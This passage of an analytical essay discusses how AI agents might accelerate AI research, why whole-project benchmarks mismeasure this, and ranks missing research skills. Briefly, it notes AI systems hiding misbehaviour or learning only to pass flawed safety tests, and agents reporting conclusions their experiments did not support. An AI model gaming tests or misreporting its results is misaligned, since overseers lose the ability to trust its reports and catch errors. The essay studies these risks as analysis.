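Safety research may benefit less than other research from automated search. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety could be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, for instance if an AI system hides its misbehavior. An agent can lower a model's loss through trial and error, but if it uses the same method on a flawed safety test, it may only learn to pass the test.

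### People can supply the missing part

In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka thinks that whether AI could do all of the research is the wrong question for forecasting how fast research will go. Paleka accepts that research needs taste and that nobody really knows how to train it, but people already have taste. A company can combine their taste with AI that shortens the loop from idea to result, and Paleka expects large gains from this without any new ideas in machine learning.

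The argument depends on a list of tasks that would make the loop faster:

- turning instructions into code, and working out what the researcher meant;
- learning a researcher's intentions over time;
- running experiments and fixing small problems that come up on the way;
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic;
- spotting anomalies in the data;
- monitoring runs and raising the alarm when something looks off.

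These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and developers can readily produce training examples for them. Since people currently do the work by typing, a company can also record its own researchers and train models to imitate them. A company that wants to speed up its research will automate these tasks first. Tests of whether agents can complete whole projects alone will then be a poor measure of how much its research has sped up.

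A company can apparently approach its threshold for dramatic acceleration while its agents remain poor at whole projects, and Anthropic looks like a good example. Its staff concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing them, but METR judged that the company's models were improving considerably faster than before and tentatively attributed most of the speedup to AI. Lorica adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

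Paleka also thinks that people measure the wrong unit. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a set of posts from 2025, distinguishes the model, the researcher, the company and the economy. It argues that the company is the best level for studying automation, because companies know their own bottlenecks and can train models to complement their staff. SWE-bench measures a model, and when Paleka wrote, there were no public studies of a whole company. METR's assessment of Anthropic is now at least a partial one.

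The word "nothing" in Paleka's title goes too far, though. Some of the reasons agents fail at whole projects are on Paleka's own list. In AutoResearchEval, agents drew conclusions their experiments didn't support and made claims that nobody could trace to their logs. An agent like that will also be bad at spotting anomalies and alerting a human colleague to them. An agent's failure to notice a broken baseline is much stronger evidence about acceleration than its failure to choose a good research question, because the team lead can choose the question.

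### Two rankings

Field's interviewees described three phases of research automation. In the first, AI is a tool that speeds people up and needs oversight. In the second, it is a collaborator that makes design decisions and poses research problems while people guide the high-level goals. In the third, AI carries out complete cycles of research, and the results improve when people stop overseeing it. Whether results improve without oversight is a useful test of full replacement, because it compares the agents with the agents plus their supervisors. An agent that beats most researchers would still fail this test if human supervision improved its results.

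The missing skills below are ranked from 1, which matters most, to 6. "Partial automation" means that people set the goals and decide what to adopt, while agents do most of the rest. The order is a judgment, and neighboring skills could easily swap places.

| Skill | Rank for full replacement | Rank for partial automation | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working toward unclear goals | 1 | 6 | A few people can choose goals for many agents |
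| Keeping a project on course | 2 | 4 | A person can redirect the work every morning |
| Reading noisy results | 3 | 1 | People decide on the basis of what agents report |
| Designing experiments | 4 | 3 | People can review a design before the runs start |
| Debugging training runs | 5 | 2 | People can't easily spot silent bugs in code they didn't write |
| Managing compute | 6 | 5 | A scaffold handles most of it in both cases |

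For judging full replacement of research engineers, the two most important missing skills are deciding what is worth doing and noticing, days later, that it no longer is. An agent working alone needs both, and neither has a good substitute. Experiment design ranks lower because search covers a good part of it. Debugging ranks low because agents are already good at it when they have a reference to compare with, although the most original research has no reference.

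When people stay involved, choosing goals goes from the most important missing skill to the least important. It takes little of researchers' time, as most of the people Owen interviewed implied, though they considered it crucial. The engineer's team lead can decide in a morning that the next model needs a better optimizer. Agents still have to work out what a vague request means, but they are now fairly good at that.

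Of the missing skills, reading noisy results matters most for judging automation because the engineer relies on the agent's reports to know what happened. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes to a training recipe, of which five really help. If it recognizes four of those five and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 95, it will report about nine improvements, four of them real. If it wrongly accepts 20%, it will report 23, still with only four real ones. The engineer then has to check more than twice as many claims to find the same improvements, which reduces the time automation saves.

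Silent bugs cause a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems they need to find errors. They also point out that automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people can review. In the optimizer project, an engineer who wrote the Muon code would at least suspect the embedding table, while one who had only read the agent's summary would accept the 3% gap as real.

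Partial automation has no clear boundary when it is measured by usefulness. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a level of AI by how much faster a company's employees would have to work without it to be as useful as they are with it. It doesn't matter under this definition whether the agents do a little of every task or all of a few tasks. This simplification is sensible for forecasting the pace of research, but it hides which skills are missing. Two companies could get the same benefit from AI even if one company's agents lack only one of the skills needed to replace its staff and the other's lack four.

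Which missing skills matter most depends on the question. For predicting when a company could run without researchers, the most important are setting goals and carrying out long projects, and GitHub issues provide almost no information about either. For judging whether research is already speeding up, it matters more whether agents report their results accurately. Bug-fixing scores are somewhat more useful for this second question, because writing and repairing code is part of the work agents take over, but they don't measure reporting accuracy, since the tests check only the patch.

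### Whether the newest models change the order

Most of the tests behind these rankings used models that are several months old, and models are improving quickly. Epoch AI has more recently tested models on its own staff's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, which Epoch AI describes as 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

Their successors came out within weeks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This supports the second premise in a general form, since even the models with the best overall benchmark scores don't yet do work of a quality that an employer would accept.

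The result is weaker evidence about the order of the six skills, because Epoch AI's staff write articles, make charts and plan studies, and don't usually debug training runs on thousands of chips. A model that fails at graphic design may still be good at comparing optimizers. The standard is also demanding, because an employee's work has to be usable as a whole. A draft with one serious error fails even if the rest is excellent, though under partial automation a colleague might fix that error in ten minutes.

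In recent results, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts at proposing experiments while using less compute, at least on tasks with a fixed metric and one experiment at a time. This is a reason to rank experiment design below skills for which no such result exists.

Current models have been tested least on the skills that rank highest. The agents in the six-day trials ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best model in AutoResearchEval was also Opus 4.8. Newer models may well have better judgment, but InnovationEval, which tested recent models, covers only one technique. Repeating the six-day trials with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside human researchers given the same time and budget, would probably do more to settle the ranking than another general benchmark.
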